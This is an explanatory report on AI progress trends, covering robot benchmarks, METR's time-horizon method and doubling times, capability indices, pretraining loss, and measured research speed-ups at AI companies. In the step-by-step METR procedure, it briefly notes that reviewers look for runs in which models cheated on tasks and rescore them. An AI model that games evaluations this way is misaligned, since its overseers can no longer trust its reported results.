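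The conditions favoured the models, because Berman and colleagues paused the simulation while each model chose its next command. Controlling a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second, but the models could issue only one every 2.5 to 5 seconds.

The models did much better when they supervised a pretrained policy, a separate neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements. But on tasks the network could already do, every model did worse than the network alone, partly because the models overrode movements that would have worked. Supervision was more useful on three new tasks that the network couldn't do at all, and Mythos Preview solved a significant share of them.

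Newer models were better overall, but not on every task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 3 per cent at finding a way round invisible walls, down from 15 per cent for Opus 4.6, but it scored 24 points higher at noticing and correcting an incomplete turn. A small tool could also help more than a new model. Giving Mythos Preview a cursor that reported which object it pointed at and how far away that object was raised the model's success rate on ten tasks from 6 to 32 per cent. If the main problem is that models can't tell exactly where things are, progress could come in jumps as engineers find better ways to give them that information.

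### Why manipulation improves more slowly

Language models learn largely from text that people had already written. No comparable collection of recorded robot movements existed, so companies have to make one. Holson explains that a person steers a robot through a task hundreds of times, and engineers then train a model on the recordings. The model may fail on a different table, under different lighting or with a different sock. He estimates that each step towards handling such changes takes about ten times as much data, which turns days of collection into weeks or months.

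Running needs fewer human demonstrations because a robot can practise in simulation. RAIBO2's engineers trained it this way, rewarding it for setting its feet down softly without slipping. Simulations are less reliable for handling objects, where small errors in contact matter much more. Rivière and Denain note that a robot can be 10 centimetres off course when crossing a room, but not when picking up a glass. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes self-driving cars as an exception to the general trouble robots have in unstructured places, and this difference in tolerance for error may also help explain why.

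Robots may need a sense of touch less than it seemed. Holson chose several of his tasks because he thought they required one, and touch sensors are far behind cameras. But Physical Intelligence's robots have no force sensors. When one spreads peanut butter, a camera near its fingers shows the knife bending and the bread giving way, and the model infers the force from those images.

Reliability is probably the slowest part to improve. A chore with ten steps, each of which works 95 per cent of the time, succeeds only about 60 per cent of the time. Raising Physical Intelligence's success rate from 52 per cent to 99.9 per cent, which the best warehouse robots may reach, would mean cutting failures 480-fold. Even if failures halved every seven months, as fast as the half-marathon winners' speed doubled, that would take about five years.

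Testing robots is also slow and expensive. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* explains that robotics leaderboards require either large simulations or real hardware, and that someone has to reset the scene after each attempt on real hardware. A language model can answer thousands of test questions in the time it takes a person to reset one scene.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) estimates that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years. It also estimates that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or faster, and that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. The estimate for robots is a judgement rather than a measured trend, and Forethought calls the work a rough research note.

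Forethought cites a figure from the investment firm ARK Invest suggesting that robots halve in cost each time production doubles, though ARK didn't publish the data behind it. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that production of humanoids was doubling every six months in 2025, from a tiny base, and that of robotic arms every eight years. Together, these figures imply that costs halve over the same periods. Forethought's range lies between the two, so by this rough check it's reasonable as an average, but the rate differs greatly between kinds of robot.

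### Crossing the human range

AI Impacts has instead measured how long machines take to get from the level of a human beginner to that of the best human. This only requires ranking performances, so it avoids most of the problem of scale. When that time is short, machines go from being worse than almost everyone at a task to better than everyone before people have had long to adjust.

Computers took about 49 years to go from beginner-level chess to surpassing the best human players, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). A 1957 program had an Elo rating of around 800, a beginner's level, though that figure comes from an unsourced chart by Moravec. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove it was the stronger player overall. AI Impacts therefore puts the end point at 2006, when the program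 Rybka reached a rating of 2902. The highest rating any human had reached by then was Kasparov's 2851, and Magnus Carlsen later peaked at 2882.

Chess programs kept improving at about the same pace after they passed people. They gained an average of 43 rating points a year from 1957 to 2006, and 47 a year from then until July 2020, when the best was rated 3558. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* shows that the best program on the Swedish rating list had 1631 points in 1984, which implies a faster gain of 58 points a year between 1984 and 2006.

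Other tasks took very different amounts of time:

- Go took more than 30 years. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates the end to 2017 but could only establish that programs had passed beginners by 1987.
- Draughts also took over 30 years, according to AI Impacts (2020).
- The video game StarCraft took about 21 years, though AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) measured only as far as a high professional level.
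- Classifying photographs took three years, from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) adds that programs had needed more than 14 years to reach the untrained level.

By this measure, humanoid robots took about a year to cross the human range in the half-marathon, since many beginners could run it in 2:40:42. But engineers had been building walking humanoids since the 1970s so, as with photographs, reaching the human range took much longer than crossing it.

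The measure works only if machines have been compared with both beginners and experts, and *AI Performance on Human Tasks* notes that for some tasks they have been compared only with experts. The tasks also differ so much that a robot that runs faster than any person may still be worse than a child at tying shoelaces. The handful of cases therefore can't show whether machines are going from beginner to expert level faster than before.

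The highest human chess rating barely rose while programs passed it. It went up by 31 points between 2006 and 2014, which improves a player's odds against a fixed opponent by about 20 per cent. Programs gained enough points between 2006 and 2020 to improve their odds about 44-fold, although human and program ratings aren't perfectly comparable because programs mostly play each other. As a teenager, Magnus Carlsen gained points faster than programs had on average since 1957, but then his rating levelled off.

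The machines may also have contributed to the human improvement. *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters* (Bilalic and Vaci, 2024) analysed 2.8 million decisions by elite players and argued that AI has made people better at chess.

Average IQ scores give a broader measure of how fast people improve at reasoning tests. The psychologist James Flynn documented gains of about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century. At that pace, a gain of 15 points, or one standard deviation, takes 50 years. Better schooling and nutrition probably explain much of the rise, and familiarity with tests may explain some of it. Average scores have fallen since the 1990s in some countries, including Norway and Denmark.

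## Trends in AI test scores

The best-known figure for how fast AI improves is the doubling time of METR's time horizon, which has fallen from about seven months to under four since 2025. Both better models and changes to the tests contributed to that fall.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable time, it uses an estimate.
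2. A model attempts each task six times, with software tools and a limit on how long it can run.
3. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated, and rescore them.
4. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.
5. The human time at which this curve crosses 50 per cent is the model's time horizon.
6. METR plots the horizons of successive models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

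For a task that takes people time t, the curve has the form

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

where h is the horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success and 27 minutes at 80 per cent. Those two figures make k about 0.58, and the rest of the curve follows:

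| Human time for the task | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 99% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 20 hours | 30% |

Success rates fall quite slowly as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of nearly five hours would fail more than a quarter of one-hour tasks but complete almost a third of 20-hour ones.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, according to METR. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

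Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected that a 50 per cent success rate is a low bar and that reliability has been the main problem with generative AI. METR replies that the 80 per cent horizon has grown at a similar rate, so it expects the same at higher success rates. That reply is weaker than it sounds, because the two figures aren't fully independent. One of the measure's designers explains in a METR note that a single curve with two adjustable numbers produces both.

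Measuring a 99 per cent horizon directly would take about 300 highly varied tasks of each length, nearly all of them free of faults. If 2 per cent were broken, every model's 99 per cent horizon would be measured as zero. The seven-second figure in the table therefore comes only from the formula and is unreliable.

### From seven months to 3.6

METR's original seven-month doubling time came from models released between 2019 and early 2025. In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection of tasks from 170 to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. With the larger collection, the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but it dropped from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023 and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024.

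These drops came from METR's revision of its tasks, not from a new model. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, so the line between them became steeper. METR considered the new collection of tasks better overall but thought it probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

The tasks changed again in November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The doubling time was about 3.6 months, and public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours.

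| METR's estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Since 2019 | About 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026 | Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 | Recent public models | About 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The 3.6-month figure is about 110 days, which is slower than the 89 days in the January revision and within January's margin of error for models since 2023 (107 to 161 days). So the chart is good evidence that growth sped up after 2023, but it doesn't clearly show that growth sped up again during 2026.

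The endpoints alone give a doubling time of 4.2 months, slightly longer than the fitted line's 3.6. The best horizon rose from about one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours over the next 20 months, which is log₂ 27, or about 4.8 doublings. A fitted line can differ because it also uses the models in between, and because METR may re-estimate an old model's horizon on new tasks. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which set the one-hour mark, the January margin of error ran from 32 to 106 minutes. Starting from the ends of that range gives doubling times of 3.5 and 5.1 months, so 3.6 and 4.2 don't really conflict.

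Even the slowest of these figures is faster than the original trend. At one doubling every seven months, the one-hour horizon would have grown to about seven hours by November 2026, roughly a quarter of what METR found.

The time horizons of individual models are much less certain than the trend. METR's original range for Claude Opus 4.5 was 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the measure's designer said he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gave a range of 5 to 66 hours for the next model, Opus 4.6. The ranges are wide because the fitted curve needs tasks that the model fails, and METR was running out of them and needed longer ones. By May 2026, it was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

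Calibrating longer tasks takes a lot of skilled work. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours. In the January collection, METR had human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the other 26. METR argues that human times range over a factor of about 10,000, so random errors barely affect the slope of the trend. But Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, pointed out that a systematic error in the times for long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. For example, if people would need only half the estimated time for the longest tasks, a 27-hour horizon would really be 13.5 hours, and the doubling time since March 2025 would be 5.3 months instead of 4.2.

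### Whose time counts

The people METR times are contractors with an average of about five years' experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin called them an "exceedingly small, biased sample" and argued that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will transform work.

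The human times have errors in both directions. METR's contractors have never seen the project before, so they are probably slower than someone who does similar work every day, and the best engineers would be faster still. This makes the horizons too long. METR also leaves out people who tried a task and failed, which makes the horizons too short, because someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take longer than that. METR excludes these attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length.

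ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to see how much this matters. Including the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people raised or lowered them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent.

Witkin's objection weakens claims such as "AI can now do a day's work" far more than it weakens the estimated growth rate, because the doubling time depends only on ratios. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon is too, and the line on the chart moves up without getting steeper.

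Errors that grow with task length are a bigger problem. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given its hardest tasks to its strongest people. If METR did, the times for those tasks are too short, and AI has progressed faster than the chart shows.

### Tasks that a computer can mark

Unlike much real work, nearly all the tasks behind the time-horizon trend can be scored by a computer. Witkin lists other differences that METR itself had pointed out. The tasks don't involve working with or against anyone else, few limit resources, and few carry a severe penalty for a mistake.

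Automatic scoring also makes a task suitable for training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and the company strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This works best when a program can check the answers, so AI companies train heavily on problems that resemble METR's. METR acknowledges that it would have to create more realistic problems than the companies use to avoid overstating real-world ability, "which is hard". It also found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored the work.

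METR also responded by measuring different kinds of work. Horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes, which is consistent with the trouble robots have handling objects. METR found similar exponential trends across these fields. If these trends continue, a field with a horizon 40 to 100 times shorter lags by three to four years if horizons double every seven months, and by under two years if they double every 3.6 months.

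The November update included tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Models are still improving at such work. On evaluation design, newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But these ratings are ranks, so they can't be used to calculate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends in such work to remain hard to establish.

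Data from inside companies provide another check. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company estimated how often its agents completed its own research tasks without help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's curve to these figures, with the midpoint of each range as the task length, gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The October figure is about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. But the increase since March implies that the horizon on this work, which nobody designed as a test, doubled roughly every five months, faster than METR's original trend.

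Reliable performance seems to have improved much less. The same curves put the 80 per cent horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, although these estimates are extrapolated to tasks far shorter than those in the table. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reached a similar conclusion from OpenAI's data for June to October. He calculated that at 80 per cent success, benchmark horizons were 33 times longer than those measured inside OpenAI and 41 times longer than those inside Google, and that the gap was widening.

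Naam's title overstates the case, since OpenAI's data also show rapid growth at the 50 per cent level. But his figures are a good reason not to treat METR's horizons as the length of job a company can hand over to AI.

### How a capability index works

The time horizon covers only tasks for which someone has estimated how long a human would take. A capability index can include any test, because the difficulty of the questions is estimated from the models' own results. The estimates use item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare people who had taken different exams.

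Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the formula for a mathematics index designed to be comparable with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Each model has an ability θ. Each question has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. Then

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A computer searches for the model abilities and the test difficulties and discriminations that best reproduce all the known results. Two models can be compared without having taken the same test if other results link them. If model A beats B on an old test and C beats A on a new one, the method can place C above B.

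Here are two invented models, with a set to 1:

| Difficulty of question | Model with ability 1 | Model with ability 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 88% | 98% |
| 0 | 73% | 95% |
| 3 | 12% | 50% |

The stronger model leads by 10 percentage points on the easy question and 38 on the hard one, although the difference in ability is 2 in both cases. An ability index can therefore show progress after an old test has become too easy to do so.

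METR's curve is a version of the same formula, with the logarithm of the time horizon as the ability and the logarithm of the time humans take on a task as the difficulty. Steady growth on an index is like a steady rise in a chess program's Elo rating, because each extra point multiplies the odds of answering a given question correctly by the same factor.

The ECI's scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. According to Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous best, GPT-6 Astra. About a week later, Epoch found that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. In September, Epoch had estimated that the best score had grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points is about four months of growth at that rate. The rise from 150 to 174 took 15 months, or about 19 points a year.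 That suggests faster progress, but the period ends on a record that was above the trend, which raises the average. The 1.9-fold speed-up in Anthropic's internal scores also suggests faster progress.

A model can be exceptional on the time horizon but not on the ECI. When Claude Mythos Preview reached about 16 hours on METR's chart in May 2026, some observers thought it had broken the trend, but Marcus pointed out that its ECI score was close to the existing trend. A high ECI score also doesn't guarantee useful work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's office. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

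### Eight curves and four measures

The gaps between doublings will keep shrinking only if growth keeps accelerating. A single change from one steady rate to another isn't enough. In April 2026 Epoch AI compared eight curves that could describe progress since 2023. It fitted each curve to models released up to a certain date, checked the curve's predictions for the following six months, then added the next model and repeated the test. This method favours curves that predict well over those that only fit past data.

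Epoch applied the curves to the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, its mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. On the time horizon, the main shapes have very different implications:

| Curve | What happens to the doubling time |
|---|---|
| One straight line | It never changes |
| Separate lines for reasoning and other models | It drops once and then stays the same |
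| Quadratic | It keeps falling, but ever more slowly |
| Exponential | It falls by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbolic | It reaches zero on a definite date |

Epoch found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures. The best predictions came from two straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Reasoning models first appeared in 2024, brought an immediate jump in scores, and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch couldn't determine an exact growth rate.

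WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its scores best. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where companies have trained hardest. This is some evidence that part of the acceleration is specific to the skills AI companies train for. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real acceleration.

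Epoch also guarded against the problem Lewis raised, that a company might release one improvement in small pieces. In one version of the analysis, it filled in a score for every day between record-setting models so that a cluster of releases wouldn't count as faster progress, and the main findings held.

A one-time change of pace is the mildest kind of acceleration. Companies found a better way to train models, and progress moved to a faster steady rate. Progress could still follow a curve on which doublings eventually come days apart, but Epoch's data gave no reason to prefer such a curve. METR had tried fitting a hyperbola to its own data up to March 2025, but an exponential fitted much better.

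Some argue that the time horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially, because an AI that could do everything people can do, at any length, would have an infinite horizon. Doublings that each take the same time would never reach infinity. METR calls this a good argument but notes that there is little data on how the change would happen. At the end of 2025, changing the assumption about how much less time each doubling takes than the one before could move the AI Futures Project's forecast for the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

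An infinite horizon would mean only that people no longer had an advantage on longer tasks. The horizon's doubling time could shrink to zero as a model approached that point, even if the model was improving at an ordinary pace.

The time horizon also could not record doublings a day apart for very long. Twenty more doublings from 27 hours would give tasks that take one person about 14,000 working years. Those doublings would take six years at 3.6 months each, or less than three weeks at one a day. Long before the twentieth, nobody could find a long enough task to test.

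### The error in predicting text

OpenAI has proposed a measure that needs neither human times nor test questions. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it does this on text that it has not seen. OpenAI published its record for a collection of its own internal code:

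| Model | Loss | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 47% |

The probabilities assume that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, and "typical" means the geometric mean.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss barely changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell sharply by GPT-6.2. METR's estimate of a sevenfold acceleration therefore compares a rapid fall since early 2026 with an unusually slow period. The acceleration is still striking because, under standard scaling laws, each further reduction in loss takes more computing power than the last, so one would expect the fall to slow.

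Pretraining loss also misses much of the progress made during the slow period. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, METR's time horizon for OpenAI's models rose about 60-fold, from under four minutes to more than three and a half hours, while the loss barely changed. Nearly all of that progress came from later stages of training and from reasoning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. The sevenfold figure therefore applies to only one part of AI development and doesn't show that AI as a whole now improves seven times faster.

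Some of the curve's shape may come from how OpenAI measured loss. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the company changed how it divides text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction, the switch could have made progress in the earlier period look slower than it was. Toby Ord was concerned that the measurement method had produced the curve's shape. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, partly because the sample of unseen text is small. Losses from different companies are also hard to compare, since each uses its own data.

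The size of the improvement depends on the lowest possible loss, which nobody knows. It can't be zero, because some of any text is unpredictable. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed about half of the avoidable error if the minimum were 0.6, but only a sixth if it were close to zero. OpenAI expects progress to look slower as models approach the minimum, although each small gain would then matter more.

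It is also unclear what a given loss allows a model to do. After more than a year of attempts, OpenAI's models suddenly began to succeed on open mathematical problems, starting with a model whose loss was about 0.76. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. If abilities do appear at such thresholds, a small drop in loss could lead to many discoveries close together.

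## How much AI speeds up research: experiments and company data

A speed-up factor depends on how much faster people work with AI. A randomised trial can measure this directly, whereas test scores measure what AI can do alone. The best-known trial found that AI made people slower.

### The developer trial

In the spring of 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects for a trial described in Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast*. The developers picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists and estimated how long each would take. METR then randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. The developers made their estimates before they knew whether AI would be allowed, so METR could use the estimates to adjust for each task's difficulty. After that adjustment, tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI than without it.

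The developers thought the opposite had happened. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed the cut had been 20 per cent, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted cuts of nearly 40 per cent.

The measured slowdown is now out of date, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and the best time horizon has since grown from about an hour to 27 hours. The developers also had an average of five years' experience with their projects, which probably left an assistant less to add. But their misjudgement still matters for any survey about AI and productivity. Work that took 1.19 times as long with AI felt as if it took 0.8 times as long, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

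METR ran a second trial in late 2025, but Kwa notes that developers now prefer working with AI so strongly that METR could not use a randomised trial to measure how much it helps them. That preference suggests AI has become much more useful, though it doesn't measure the gain. It can also bias a trial, because if developers hold back the tasks they would most hate to do by hand, the trial leaves out the cases where AI helps most.

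### Choosing experiments

Researchers also have to decide which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. For *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) wrote eight new research tasks to test how well AI models do this compared with people. The tasks cover subjects such as selecting training data, training language models and making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn have kept the tasks secret so that future models can't learn the answers.

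In each attempt, a person or a model acted as the Researcher, who described experiments but couldn't write or run the code for them. A separate AI agent, the Coder, carried out each experiment on a single chip and reported the results. The Researcher then designed the next experiment. The Coder was always Claude Opus 4.8, and nobody told it whether the Researcher was human. An attempt ended after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of calendar time, whichever came first.

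The 24 human experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the relevant field before starting. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt set the standard for the models.

Jaffe and Sherburn then compared how much chip time people and models needed to reach the same score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, which means it needed about 17 hours of chip time to match what the best expert did in 40. The 95 per cent interval for the multiplier runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so Opus 5.5 likely beat the experts, but the margin is very unclear. It also cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts.

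The standard for the models was fairly strict. Each model's result was an average over six attempts, while the human result was the best from an average of three experts per task. But the tasks gave quick feedback and a program could score them, which probably suits models better than much real research does.

The trend depends heavily on the measure. The best multiplier doubled every 14 months before December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. But the models' final scores, regardless of how much chip time they used, doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

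A model can have a high speed multiplier and still finish only slightly ahead of an expert, because progress within an attempt slows down. Suppose an expert reaches 95 per cent of her final score in 20 hours and spends another 20 on the last 5 per cent. A slightly better model might reach her final score in 20 hours, which gives it a multiplier of 2, and finish only 5 per cent ahead. A company that is short of chips would care about the multiplier, but one that wants a result no person could reach would care more about the final score.

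Every attempt used the same Coder, which keeps coding skill out of the comparison but also means that 2.3 isn't a speed-up factor for research as a whole. The test leaves out choosing a problem and writing and debugging code. Each attempt ran one experiment at a time, so the test also leaves out managing large clusters. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a longer run gives a researcher more chances to learn from earlier results, while more chips only allow more experiments in each round. A twofold multiplier in their test therefore means half the time on the same chip, and doesn't mean that half as many chips would be enough.

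They also put their trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. This raised the model's probability that better research taste alone could sustain acceleration from 51 to 88 per cent, and moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this substitution naive because it assumes that eight small tasks represent research at the leading companies and that a trend less than a year old will continue.

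### Code and training speed at Anthropic

AI companies can observe far more research than any trial could cover, but they have no control group. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, compares the company's recent work with its earlier work and, in a few cases, with people doing the same task.

The amount of code each engineer merged per day stayed roughly constant from 2021 to 2024. Kwa reports that it was 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. The rise began when Claude could run code itself and steepened when models could work longer without help, so it is hard to explain without AI. But Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

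Anthropic also gives each new model the same test. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

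The models' result therefore improved about 17-fold in 11 months, or doubled every 2.7 months. But the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code was, and Anthropic warns against treating it as a speed-up of real training. On the NanoGPT speedrun, where the code had already been much improved, Claude Opus 4.8 gained only about 1.5 per cent. The code a company uses to train its main models is probably closer to the speedrun's, since skilled engineers have already worked hard on it.

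The test is better evidence that Claude overtook people at this kind of work within a year. The comparison is still incomplete, because Anthropic doesn't estimate how fast a person could make the code run, given a week.

In another experiment, Claude-powered agents worked on an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of zero meant doing no better than the weak supervisor, and 100 per cent meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 per cent in a week. The agents reached 97 per cent in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. If the researchers worked ordinary weeks, the agents spent about ten times as many hours. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

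Anthropic has also tried to measure models' judgement. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's next step. It rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview's 64 per cent of the time.

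The humans had chosen badly at these moments. At 127 others, when the researcher's next step was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. With success rates of 64 per cent against bad choices and 20 per cent against strong ones, a model would beat the researcher overall only if the researcher chose badly more than two-thirds of the time. The results show that models are getting better at research judgement, but in early 2026 a good researcher would still have been wise to ignore most of their suggestions.

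### From lines of code to research output

Kwa estimates that eight times as much code makes a researcher about 2.8 times as productive, assuming that researchers used to spend half their time coding. Kwa's main finding is that this estimate hardly depends on how well extra code can replace other work, such as thinking and writing.

A researcher's code output depends on how much they write in an hour and how many hours they spend coding. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers who can code faster will move time to that other work, so AI must make coding enormously faster for them to produce eight times as much code. A smaller hourly speed-up is enough if code is a good substitute, because they will then spend nearly all their time coding. In the table, σ is the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work.

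| σ | Hourly speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher's total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114 times | 3.5% | 2.6 times |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.8 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.1 times |

The last column is stable partly because Anthropic's figure for the rise in code output happens to be close to a factor of e², or about 7.4, where the estimate is least sensitive to σ. If output had risen 20-fold, the estimate would depend much more on σ.

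The eightfold rise also rules out the possibility that each piece of code is useless without a fixed amount of other work. If that were true, then even if coding took no time, researchers could only double their other work by spending all their time on it, so they would have reason to write only twice as much code.

The share of time that researchers used to spend coding matters much more. Kwa assumed 50 per cent because it was roughly the middle of the answers that colleagues and others found reasonable. With the simplest version of the formula (σ = 1), a share of 30 per cent gives 1.9 times the output and a share of 70 per cent gives 4.3 times. Anthropic could narrow this range by publishing how its researchers divided their time before AI.

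There are several other objections to the estimate:

- AI may speed up routine code more than code where a mistake would be expensive. When Kwa modelled the two kinds separately, the gain fell to between 2.3 and 2.7 times.
- AI may use more lines to do the same job. In the 2025 trial, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Taking 1.83 as the middle estimate reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and the gain in output to roughly 1.8 to 2.1 times.
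- Researchers may write code because doing so with AI is fun. The model assumes that they divide their time in whatever way produces the most research.
- More code may not produce more good ideas. One reader replied to Kwa that their team could test more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often.

The strongest objection is probably that AI writes longer code, although Kwa doubts that this accounts for more than a factor of two. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and newer models don't write much longer code, so length can't easily explain the later rise to 8 times.

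The model's estimate could also be too low, because it includes only AI's help with coding. If AI also made the rest of the work 1.3 times faster, the estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

Kwa's central estimate for the effect of coding agents is a factor of about 2.5. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside assessment from shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, estimated that AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic only about 1.6 times faster, up from about 1.4 times at the start of 2026.

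Anthropic said in April that AI's contribution to its overall pace was "well short of" a sustained doubling. This is compatible with Kwa's estimate, because progress depends on computing power for experiments as well as on labour. With the exponent of 0.55 on labour, researchers who are 2.5 times as productive make the company progress about 1.7 times as fast. Doubling the company's rate of progress would require each researcher to be about 3.5 times as productive.

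### What people report about themselves

In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and company founders, about how much AI helps them. The median respondent reported working 3 times faster with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question.

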